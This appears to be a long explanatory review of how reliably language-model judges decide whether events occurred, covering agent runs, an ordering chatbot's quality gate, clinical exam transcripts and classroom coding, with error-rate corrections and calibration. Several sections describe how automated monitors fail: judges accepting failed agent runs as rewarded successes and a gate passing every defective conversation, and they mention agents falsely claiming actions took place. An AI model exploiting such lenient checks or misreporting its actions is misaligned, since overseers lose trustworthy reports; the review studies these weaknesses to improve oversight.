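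When reviewers label too leniently, some false positives go uncounted. If a reviewer and a judge both fail to notice that a file wasn't saved, the judge's "yes" counts as correct.

Rosset and colleagues also tested an older judge design, WebVoyager, with an old and a newer model.

| Judge | Failures accepted, in-house set | Failures accepted, outside set | Successes rejected, in-house set | Successes rejected, outside set |
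|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

The newer model accepted far fewer failures but rejected more successes. Overall, it was better at telling the two apart, with Youden's J rising from 0.31 to 0.46 on the in-house set and from 0.28 to 0.54 on the outside set. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before seeing the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Its developers tuned it on the 140 in-house runs, so the 8% from the outside set is the better estimate of its false-positive rate. The verifier still rejected nearly a third of the successes.

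### Judge errors as training rewards

A false positive can do more damage when the judge's verdict is a training reward. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. In one run the reward came from a program that inspects the phone's state, and in the other three it came from the simple prompt, each time with a different model. The same kind of program then measured how often each trained agent succeeded.

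The table shows each source's errors on the 205 relevant recordings in MobileJudgeBench, of which 127 are failures and 78 are successes. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Reward source | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Best result, easy tasks | Best result, all tasks | Final result, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6% | 1 | 10 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
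| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 11 | 5 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 4 | 19 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 18 | 5 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 errors, but GPT-5.2 mostly rejected successes and Qwen mostly accepted failures. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 had a success rate 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks than the one trained with Qwen, as one would expect if rewarding failures does more harm than withholding rewards for successes.

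Wang and colleagues call this result only suggestive. It compares the best saved version of each agent, and the final versions tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks. The reported computing time corresponds to one training run per reward source, so a gap of 2.7 points could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini accepted more failures than GPT-5.2 but produced a better agent, so false positives aren't the only thing that matters. The program's lead is partly due to the evaluation using the same checks as the reward.

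Judges also select recorded runs for training. In *ANCHOR* (2026), annotators agreed with 87 of 100 verdicts by a judge that filters synthetic runs, and the paper describes most of the disagreements as borderline. If such a filter accepts a failed run, that run becomes a training example for the next agent.

### An ordering agent whose quality gate passed everything

The studies above test judges on collected recordings. Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) instead examined the checks built into their own company Lumivate's chat agent, which takes food and drink orders, in this case for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns. A judge marked each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate quality gate gave the overall verdict.

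In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations. A human analyst read the same conversations along with the agent's tool calls and confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate therefore passed every conversation in which the agent failed to do its job properly. The analyst's figure counts defects rather than faulty conversations, so it doesn't show what share of the batch should have failed.

This is only partly a judging error, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In another set of 220 conversations, the gate passed all 220, although the judge wrote a bug note for 125. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge's form had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 were filed under brand voice. In an older set of 381 conversations,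 the gate failed 121, but only because the agent had not replied.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects, but the form and the gate then discarded its findings. The evidence that findings were discarded is strong. The evidence that the judge detected the defects is weaker, because nobody checked whether its 125 notes were correct, and the notes come from a different set than the 23 confirmed defects. The judge wrote notes for 57% of conversations. Two annotators read a sample of 80 without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common, for a combined rate of 20%. Unless the annotators missed most of the defects or the sample was unusually clean, many of the judge's notes were false alarms. Connecting the notes to the gate would have blocked more than half of the 220 conversations.

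Zhang and colleagues also report that the judge was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as use of the wrong language, than at catching faults that require comparing several turns. In one conversation, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says "just confirm my order". To decide whether the agent handled the order correctly, a judge has to connect that request with an offer made three turns earlier. The paper gives only rough ratings for these kinds of fault, such as "medium" and "very low".

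Other designs avoid both problems. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar and colleagues used a fixed rule that failed any conversation in which the judge found a false claim that an action had taken place.

The study covers one company, one product and one brand. The generated conversations deliberately include many difficult situations, and Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to miss a smaller share of defects with real customers. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and the disagreement between the two later annotators suggests that one reader will miss some. The disconnected gate is a fault in this company's software, and nobody knows how common it is elsewhere.

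### Other deployed systems

Few companies publish error rates for the judges they use, and none appears to have published a false-positive rate for event questions on live traffic. Laskar and colleagues, who work at the phone-service company Dialpad, come closest. They tested 22 models on whether a call-centre agent carried out a step, and the models were 75 to 87.5% accurate. On these questions and similar ones about service quality, three of the decision models were right 91 to 96% of the time when they gave an answer a probability of at least 0.9.

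Laskar and colleagues' other figures suggest that one answer was harder to get right than the other. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so it drops when a model does badly on either. The model Clef scored 87.5% on both accuracy and macro-F1 for the service-quality questions, but for the questions about steps its accuracy was 84.8% and its macro-F1 was 76.3%. If agents usually carry out the required steps, the harder answer was probably "no", which would mean that Clef often failed to notice when an agent skipped a step. Laskar and colleagues don't give separate results for each answer, and the labels come from stored company data with no record of how they were made.

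*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that must pass a human review, with critical errors in fewer than 5% of the reviewed segments. This limit is a target for the agent and doesn't measure the judge's error rate.

### Recovering the true rate from the judge's reported rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for recovering the base rate from a judge's share of yes answers, originally for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models.

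With *b* as the base rate, *s* as the true-positive rate and *t* as the true-negative rate, the expected share of yes answers is again

*y* = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*).

Collecting the terms that contain *b* gives

*y* = *b* × (*s* + *t* − 1) + (1 − *t*),

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*y* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

For the invented judge and its 1,000 conversations, the reported rate is 91.5%, the true-positive rate is 95% and the true-negative rate is 40%. The corrected rate is (0.915 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.315 / 0.35 = 0.90, which matches the true rate. When only 10% of conversations contain the step, the reported rate is 63.5%, and the same formula gives 0.035 / 0.35 = 0.10.

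In practice, *s* and *t* are estimates from a limited number of human-labeled conversations. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *b*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of conversations the judge reads, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of human-labeled conversations without and with the step. Suppose the company labels 100 of each. The 95% margin of error is then about ±12 points when the true rate is 90%, and about ±26 points when it is 10%. The correction is clearly worthwhile in the second case, since the uncorrected figure is 53 points too high, but in the first case the uncorrected figure is only 1.5 points off.

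If people instead labeled 200 random conversations and ignored the judge, the margin at a true rate of 90% would be only about ±4 points. Using a weak judge can therefore give a worse estimate than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

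The formula can also give impossible results. The invented judge is expected to answer yes at least 60% of the time, even if no conversation contains the step. If it answers yes for 58% of a sample, the corrected rate is −6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because the true-negative rate came from only three labels.

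Lumivate's gate is an extreme case. A gate that passes every conversation has a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%, so the formula becomes 0/0, and no correction can recover the defect rate from the gate's reports. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true defect rate of 29 to 56%. They present this only as an illustration because they never measured how often the gate flags good conversations, and their estimate of how many defects it catches counts recurring patterns instead of conversations.

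Even with plenty of labels, the correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labeled conversations and the new ones. It still works if the share of conversations with the step changes, as long as *s* and *t* stay the same. Fiedler corrected the scores of two models using error rates measured on only one of them, and in one comparison the corrected scores favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

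In the phone recordings, GPT-5-mini with the simple prompt gave a success rate of about 83% for the agent built on the same model, compared with 78% from the human labels. Correcting the 83% with the judge's overall true-positive rate of 95% and the 10.7% false-positive rate measured on the other agents gives about 86%. The correction moves the estimate further from the human figure because the judge accepted this agent's failures more than three times as often as the other agents' failures.

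## Checklists applied to conversations between people

A transcript is often the only record of a conversation between two people. Many of the acts an examiner looks for are things people say, such as asking a question, explaining a result or praising a student. Unlike backing up a phone, these acts appear in the transcript itself, so the hard part is deciding whether a particular sentence counts as the act.

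### Clinical interviews with spoiled steps

Medical schools run practical exams called objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs). In the French version, a student spends 7 to 10 minutes interviewing an actor who plays a patient, while an examiner marks about 20 steps as done or not done. *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (Huang, Bourgeade and Illina, 2026) tested whether models could do the marking, using ten scenarios with a total of 179 criteria, such as "Inquires about the start of the symptoms".

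Recordings of real examinations are confidential, so GPT-4o wrote the conversations, two for each scenario. In one, the student was supposed to carry out every step on the list. For the other, the researchers replaced about half the criteria with distorted versions, so that the student would skip those steps or do them badly. For example, one original criterion requires the student to calculate the patient's yearly tobacco use, and the distorted version allows the student to discuss smoking without giving a number.

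The judge received the transcript and one criterion. It had to write a short justification and quote the relevant passages as evidence before giving its verdict. The researchers wanted the judge to reason before deciding, but they did not test it without this requirement, so the results don't show whether the requirement helped.

GPT-4o also produced the first version of the reference labels, which the researchers then reviewed and corrected. By these labels, the student failed 19 of the 179 criteria (10.6%) in the unspoiled conversations and 71 (39.7%) in the spoiled ones. The table compares several judges given the basic prompt with a program that always answers "done".

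| Judge | Accuracy, unspoiled | Accuracy, spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Always "done" | 89.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.5% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 83.2% |

GPT-4o got only one more criterion right than the program on the unspoiled conversations, but 44 more on the spoiled ones. Three of the other four models did worse than the program on the unspoiled conversations. A researcher with only the unspoiled conversations could not have told a careful judge from one that never read the transcript.

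Accuracy still combines false positives with false negatives. GPT-4o made 27 errors on the spoiled conversations, so it may have accepted anywhere from none of the 71 failed steps to 27 of them (38%). If it accepted none, it rejected a quarter of the completed steps. On the unspoiled conversations, it made 18 errors and may have accepted anywhere from none to 18 of the 19 failed steps.

Some models clearly made the opposite error, rejecting steps that had been completed. Llama 3.1 8B was right only about half the time on the unspoiled conversations. At most 19 of its errors there could be false positives, so it must have rejected more than 60 of the 160 completed steps. Huang and colleagues also describe gpt-oss-20b as tending to be too strict. Qwen3-32B sometimes read "or" as "and", so it could fail a student who had asked only about memory problems when the criterion was "memory or concentration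 problems". Splitting such criteria into separate questions raised its accuracy on the spoiled conversations from 84.4% to 90.5%.

In another variant, the judge first extracted the relevant passages and then decided from those alone. This generally lowered accuracy, because the evidence for a step was often spread over several turns and the extraction missed some of it. On the unspoiled conversations, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 69.3%, so it rejected at least 36 completed steps.

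GPT-4o wrote the conversations, drafted the labels and then served as one of the judges, so some of its false positives may have counted as correct. No clinician checked the labels. The researchers also tested the judges on two real recordings from tutorials in which a teacher played the doctor, with 38 criteria in total. GPT-4o scored 83.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 87.0%, but without the share of steps that the teachers completed, nobody can compare these scores with what a judge would score by always answering "done".

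### Strict and relaxed wording

While preparing the labels, Huang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o marked fewer steps as done when told to "strictly evaluate" whether the student explicitly performed an action than when asked to "evaluate whether this criterion is met".

They measured the difference with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

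A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.9 when GPT-4o repeated the task with the same prompt, and 0.66 between the strict and relaxed prompts. If the model marked 80% of steps as done under the relaxed prompt and 70% under the strict one, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that it changed its verdict on about 13% of the steps. If it marked 75% as done in each of two runs with the same prompt, a kappa of 0.9 would mean that it changed its verdict on about 4%.

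One criterion requires the student to ask how often the patient smokes. The student asks only "Do you smoke?", and the patient replies "I smoke ten cigarettes a day". Under the researchers' relaxed standard, the student passes because the information came up, even though the patient volunteered it. Under their strict standard, the student has to draw out the information or acknowledge it, for instance by remarking that this seems quite frequent.

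Even under the strict standard, a judge can pass a student who never asked how often the patient smokes. If the student learned this without asking, yes is the wrong answer to "Did the student ask how often the patient smokes?" but the right answer to "Did the student find out how often the patient smokes?" Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because the model answers each version consistently. The prompt has to specify whether the student must perform the act or only obtain the information.

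### Other studies of clinical interviews

*Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) also found consistent scores that often differed from the experts'. Four models scored ten recorded English-language interviews using a scale with 28 items, such as avoiding jargon and acknowledging how an illness affects the patient, each rated from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o scored the interviews five times, its agreement with itself was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But the models matched the 174 scores that experts had agreed on only 27 to 44% of the time.

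The models scored within one point of the experts 67 to 87% of the time. This is a lenient test on a five-point scale, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4. The models were 75 to 88% accurate at separating scores of 3 or more from lower ones, but this could partly reflect a high share of proficient students, much like the 89.4% for always answering "done". Most of the items also concern how well the student did something, so these results are weaker evidence about event questions than the French ones. In both studies, having the model extract passages first made it less accurate.

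Shakur and colleagues (2024), cited by Geathers and colleagues, did ask an event question. They had GPT-4 decide from transcripts of 2,027 recorded examinations whether the student summarised the patient's medical history. GPT-4 agreed closely with human graders (kappa 0.88). This may be an easier question than whether the student asked about one detail, because a summary is a fairly distinct part of an interview.

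Agreement between a model and human evaluators can also depend on how much of the examination the transcript captures. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compares scores by GPT-4o-mini and human evaluators for 67 recorded dialogues. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.41 over all 14 scenarios and 0.85 over only those in which the student talked to a patient and didn't have to analyse documents. This is probably because a transcript leaves out much of what a student does with a document. The researchers call these results preliminary, and agreement on scores doesn't guarantee agreement on individual steps.

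### Classroom and tutoring codes

Education researchers label, or "code", what teachers and students do in each turn of a lesson. Applying a code means judging whether an event occurred, such as the teacher asking a student to explain their reasoning. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025) tested six models on 63 transcripts of mathematics lessons with 10,522 coded teacher utterances. The reference labels came from trained educators whose agreement with each other was above 0.90. All six models had higher recall than precision overall.

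Claude 4.5 Opus had the best overall results. The table shows its results when the prompt contained only definitions and when it also contained all the examples from the human coders' manual.

| Teacher's move | Precision, definitions | Recall, definitions | Precision, all examples | Recall, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone together | 35% | 13% | 54% | 55% |
| Relating to another student's idea | 54% | 66% | 64% | 75% |
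| Restating a student's words | 51% | 88% | 58% | 93% |
| Revoicing (rephrasing an idea) | 27% | 53% | 23% | 60% |
| Pressing for accuracy | 72% | 62% | 77% | 62% |
| Pressing for reasoning | 20% | 96% | 24% | 98% |

Pressing for reasoning was the most extreme case. Across the models and prompts, recall was at least 90%, but precision was about 15 to 27%, so roughly three quarters or more of the yes answers were wrong. One cause may be that the models rely on keywords. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which models treated any question starting with "Why" as pressing for reasoning. A model that does this would count "Why are you out of your seat?" as a request for a mathematical explanation.

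This low precision is compatible with a low false-positive rate because the move is so rare. The published figures imply that teachers pressed for reasoning in about 1% of the utterances. In 10,000 utterances, Opus with definitions alone would then find 96 of the 100 real cases and wrongly mark about 384 others, giving a precision of 20% and a false-positive rate of about 4%. A researcher using these labels to count how often teachers press for reasoning would still get almost five times the true number.

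Opus had an overall precision of 56% with all the examples, and Vanacore and Kizilcec conclude that nearly half of the moves it identified were false positives. But the 56% appears to be an average over the categories, which counts a rare move as much as a common one, rather than the share of all its labels that were right. Ahtisham and colleagues, however, ran GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the same lessons, and their published figures imply that roughly half of the 30,300 labels were wrong.

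The models in that study also wrote a justification for each label. A teacher's turn counts as restating only if it repeats a student's words exactly, but one model wrongly applied that label with the justification that the teacher repeated a key part "for clarification, changing the words". The wording of such justifications can help predict which labels are wrong, but requiring models to write them evidently doesn't prevent false positives.

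Precision also varies widely with the prompt and the category, ranging from 10 to 87% in earlier research that Ahtisham and colleagues cite. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) found that agreement with human coders on several one-to-one tutoring moves was often below 0.20. A tutor who says "What next?" may be prompting the student, giving support or probing the student's thinking, depending on the preceding turns.

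Models do better when the event is easy to recognise and the question covers a whole session. In *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether the tutor praised the student at any point in each of 50 transcripts, and whether the student made a mathematical error. The models were 94 to 98% accurate on praise and 82 to 88% accurate on errors, which can be harder to judge without seeing the student's work. Human coders found praise in 44% of the transcripts and errors in 50%, so a judge couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. But the researchers report only accuracy, and each misjudged transcript changes it by two points.

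### Rare categories

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, studied medical students who practised interviews with a patient simulated by ChatGPT. Human experts coded the students' turns with 12 categories, and routine background questions made up about 54% of the data. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for routine questions, 0.13 for repeated questions, and 0.11 for vague questions and off-topic remarks. To recognise a repeated question, a judge has to compare it with everything the student asked earlier. Low agreement on a rare category doesn't show whether a judge misses nearly every case or marks far too many, because both can produce a kappa close to 0.

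In another experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered a separate yes/no question about each of the 12 categories for 500 turns, or 6,000 decisions per model. About 60% of the answers were "no", which Li, Tang and colleagues see as a possible bias toward "no".

The opposite seems to be true. In another sample from the same project, the experts assigned a little over one category per turn. At that rate, only about 600 of the 6,000 correct answers would be "yes", whereas each model answered "yes" about 2,400 times. At least 1,800 of those answers would then be false positives, a false-positive rate of about a third or more.

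Some of these false positives may come from the labels. The experts mostly chose the category that fit best, but the judge answered a separate yes/no question about whether the turn fit each definition. Asking whether chest pain gets worse on the stairs both tests a medical hypothesis and seeks details of a symptom. A judge could reasonably answer yes for both categories, and one answer would count as wrong. The false positives were in fact concentrated in a few broad categories that overlap with others.

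### Events that models miss

Models also miss events that took place. Given only definitions, the six models in the classroom study found 8 to 25% of the times a teacher tried to keep everyone together, for instance by checking that the whole class was following. When GPT-5 was given all the examples, its recall on this move rose from 11% to 60%, while its precision barely changed.

The direction of error also varied between codes in *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.1 to code students' conversations in mathematics lessons. The model overused the code for suggesting a next step, with a precision of 52% and a recall of 82%. For mathematical claims, precision was 89% and recall 66%, so it missed about a third of the claims but seldom marked one wrongly. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers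 revised the definitions and retested the model on the same transcripts. They also corrected inconsistent human labels, which accounted for most of the rise in the F1 score for questions from 0.72 to 0.95.

The students disputed some of the labels. When one boy said "Sixty. Seventy.", the model coded it as a claim. He objected that he was only counting, and that making a claim means saying that something is the answer. The researchers agreed that their coding scheme makes this distinction and that the model had missed it. The students accepted most of the labels they were shown, but only four students took part.

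The pattern goes back at least to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), which had ChatGPT-3.5 look for nine behaviours in 1,634 chatbot replies. ChatGPT-3.5 found empathy in 146 replies, while human annotators found it in 618. But it decided that the chatbot had ignored the user in 696 replies, while the annotators decided this in only 170. It marked three of the behaviours less often than the annotators did and six more often, so it did not simply tend to answer yes.

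Finch and colleagues also read the model's explanations for 40 disagreements per behaviour. The model missed some cases of empathy because it treated the examples in a definition as requirements. For instance, it rejected a reply that acknowledged the user's stress because the reply didn't also offer support. Other errors came from overlooking earlier turns or attributing a statement to the wrong speaker. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the newer results also show too many detections in some categories and too few in others.

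### Human examiners

People also report events that never took place. Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Action Assurance*, studied examiners marking medical students in a 12-minute virtual-reality simulation of a children's emergency. The students chose their actions from menus, so the software logged each one. The researchers then used the video to record whether each action was directed at the child, the carer, the nurse or an object.

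Four clinical examiners each marked the same 30 students. They described what they saw while watching, then explained their grades while filling in the marking form. Of the resulting 120 transcripts, 73 (60.8%) contained at least one false claim when compared with the record. Half of the 104 false claims described an action that was absent from the record, and the other half attributed a real action to the wrong person. One examiner said that a student had requested a lumbar puncture, a procedure to collect spinal fluid, and later marked the student down for it, although the student had never requested one.

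The examiners mostly agreed on the grades, with chance-corrected agreement of about 0.65 to 0.86, so comparing their marks would not have revealed the problem. Rogers and colleagues judged that 53 of the false claims affected a grade. Correcting them lowered the overall scores of 20 students and raised those of three, so the errors had mostly inflated scores. The corrections also lowered the pass mark, which depends on the whole group's grades, and one student who had failed would have passed.

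One examiner claimed 21 actions that were absent from the record, while another claimed four. The study covers four examiners and one scenario, and a single researcher identified the errors. Its error categories exclude real actions that an examiner overlooked, so it can't show whether examiners lean toward false positives. The 60.8% figure is the share of assessments with at least one false claim, and an examiner makes many claims in each assessment, so it isn't comparable with a judge's false-positive rate.

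## Measurements of confidence and of the lean toward yes

Someone who relies on a judge can check only some of its answers by hand, so it makes sense to start with those that have the lowest confidence. This catches false positives only if they have lower confidence than the judge's correct yes answers.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the confidence of 14 judges in three ways. In the simplest, the model states a number along with its verdict. The model generates that number like any other text, so it can reflect the prompt as much as the evidence. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the numbers that ten judges gave by warning them that they had been "consistently overconfident" in the past, although the warning contained no information about the cases they were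 judging.

Another method uses the probability of the answer token. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a score. If the scores for "yes" and "no" are *l*₁ and *l*₀, the probability of yes among those two options is

*p* = exp(*l*₁) / (exp(*l*₁) + exp(*l*₀)).

The probabilities of "yes" and "no" can hide doubt, because they add up to 1 even when the conversation doesn't settle the question. If the model has written out its reasoning first, the probability may only show that the answer follows from that reasoning, which may rest on a misreading. Many users also can't obtain these probabilities. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

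The remaining method is to repeat the question. Tian and colleagues ran each judge ten times with some randomness and took the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence, so eight matching verdicts out of ten gave 80%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers to 12 questions, and its verdicts flipped between 0% and 46% of the time, depending on the question. Repetition exposes this kind of instability but misses errors that the judge makes every time. If a judge always takes "ok, will do" as a report that the backup took place, all ten runs will agree, giving a confidence of 100%. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude missed most errors in other models' responses, and repeated sampling did not help.

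### Calibration

Suppose a judge answers yes for 100 conversations, stating 95% confidence each time, and the step took place in 60 of them. Its confidence is 35 points too high. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

*ECE* = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. Here there is only one group, so the error is 35 points.

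Replacing every 95% with 60% would make the judge perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone find the 40 false positives, because all 100 answers would still have the same confidence.

Tian and colleagues tested their judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. When the judges stated their own confidence, the calibration error ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o's error was 39 points with stated confidence, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with repeated runs, so repetition did not fix its overconfidence. These figures may overstate the problem, because Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time and guessing between two options should give 50%. The scoring presumably also counted something else as an error, such as a verdict that changed when the two answers swapped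 places.

Hsiao found much smaller errors when judges decided whether a source text supports a claim, a task closer to event questions. The sources included dialogues and meetings. The table shows six of the ten judges.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, warning and arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0 points | 4.1 points |
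| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7 points | 9.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2 points | 8.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7 points | 13.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1 points | 11.2 points |

The newer GPT and Claude models were worse calibrated than the older ones, and only Gemini improved. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 general questions. It also found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

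An average over all answers can't show whether the yes answers are overconfident. Hsiao describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the basic prompt as especially overconfident at low probabilities, where it was rejecting the claim. Its most overconfident errors were therefore probably false negatives.

Token probabilities can be more misleading than stated ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two on 490 pairs of answers. When the judge stated a probability of at least 80% that the first answer was better, the stated probability averaged 88% and the first answer won 76% of the time. When the token probability was at least 80%, it averaged 98% and the first answer won 61% of the time.

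### Does confidence separate true from false yes answers?

On event questions, a judge's confidence has mostly been a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. In Advani's test, judges' confidence-weighted verdicts barely distinguished false successes from real ones. Jhang's model was almost as confident about unfinished tasks as about activities that had taken place, and the phone judges that Wang and colleagues tested rated nearly every verdict "high". Laskar and colleagues' decision models were usually right about service calls when they were highly confident, but the published figures don't separate yes verdicts from no verdicts. No study appears to report how well a judge's stated confidence ranks its correct yes answers above its wrong ones on event questions.

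On questions other than whether an event occurred, a model's probabilities carry some useful information. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave eight decision models pairs of answers and added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them. Most cues mainly changed verdicts that the model was unsure of. But well-calibrated models could still be biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

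*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) estimates confidence with linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a judge's internal activity. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack.

### Agreeableness in judges

A judge may also lean toward yes regardless of the evidence. In a National University of Singapore study, Jain and colleagues had 14 language models write feedback on student programs, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, counting an item as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

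Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Because only about 8% of the feedback was invalid, these rates give an accuracy of about 82%, while a program that accepted everything would be right 92% of the time. Anyone choosing a judge by accuracy would therefore reject the one that caught the most invalid feedback.

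A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because the judges tended to miss the same items. If each judge independently caught 25% of the invalid items, all 14 would miss a given item less than 2% of the time. In fact, all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid items.

Jain and colleagues got better results by treating feedback as invalid if at least four judges rejected it. This "minority veto" accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. It also needs some human labels, which the researchers used to choose the threshold of four.

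Their regression method estimates how often each model's feedback is valid. It applies the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to every pairing of 14 models and 14 judges at once. From the 196 observed shares of yes answers, it estimates 42 unknowns: each model's share of valid feedback, and each judge's true-positive and true-negative rates.

The shares alone can't determine the answer, because strict judges rating good feedback can produce the same shares as lenient judges rating worse feedback. Human labels for some of the models resolve this. Without labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it was about the same as the best voting method's, and with labels for five, it was 1.2 points.

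Jain and colleagues describe this error of 1.2 points as twice as good as the veto's largest error, 2.8 points. But the method uses labels for five of the six models, which leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 appears to be an average of single errors, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. The method also assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every model's output, which Fiedler found was false in another setting. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related correction that can let the judge's error rates vary between groups of outputs. Neither method identifies which yes answers are false.

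No one appears to have repeated this experiment with newer judges. Hsiao's results suggest that the lean depends partly on the task. A balanced accuracy of 81.3% implies a true-negative rate of at least 62.6%, even if the judge accepts every valid item. Both studies tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this calculation, all three rejected at least 61% of the unsupported claims, but none rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid code feedback.

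Some newer judges also lean less toward yes on agent transcripts. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted far fewer failed runs than GPT-4.1-mini but also rejected far more correct ones. The lean has not disappeared, since GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of failed code fixes in Li's tests.

### When the question names the event

One possible cause of confident false positives, mentioned earlier, is that the question itself suggests the event.

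Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, tested nine open models on legal, medical and financial cases, wording the question about each case in many ways. In the multiple-choice version, with the simplest wording, Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time when the question named the correct category and 28% when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%, so the category named in the question made much less difference to the larger model's accuracy.

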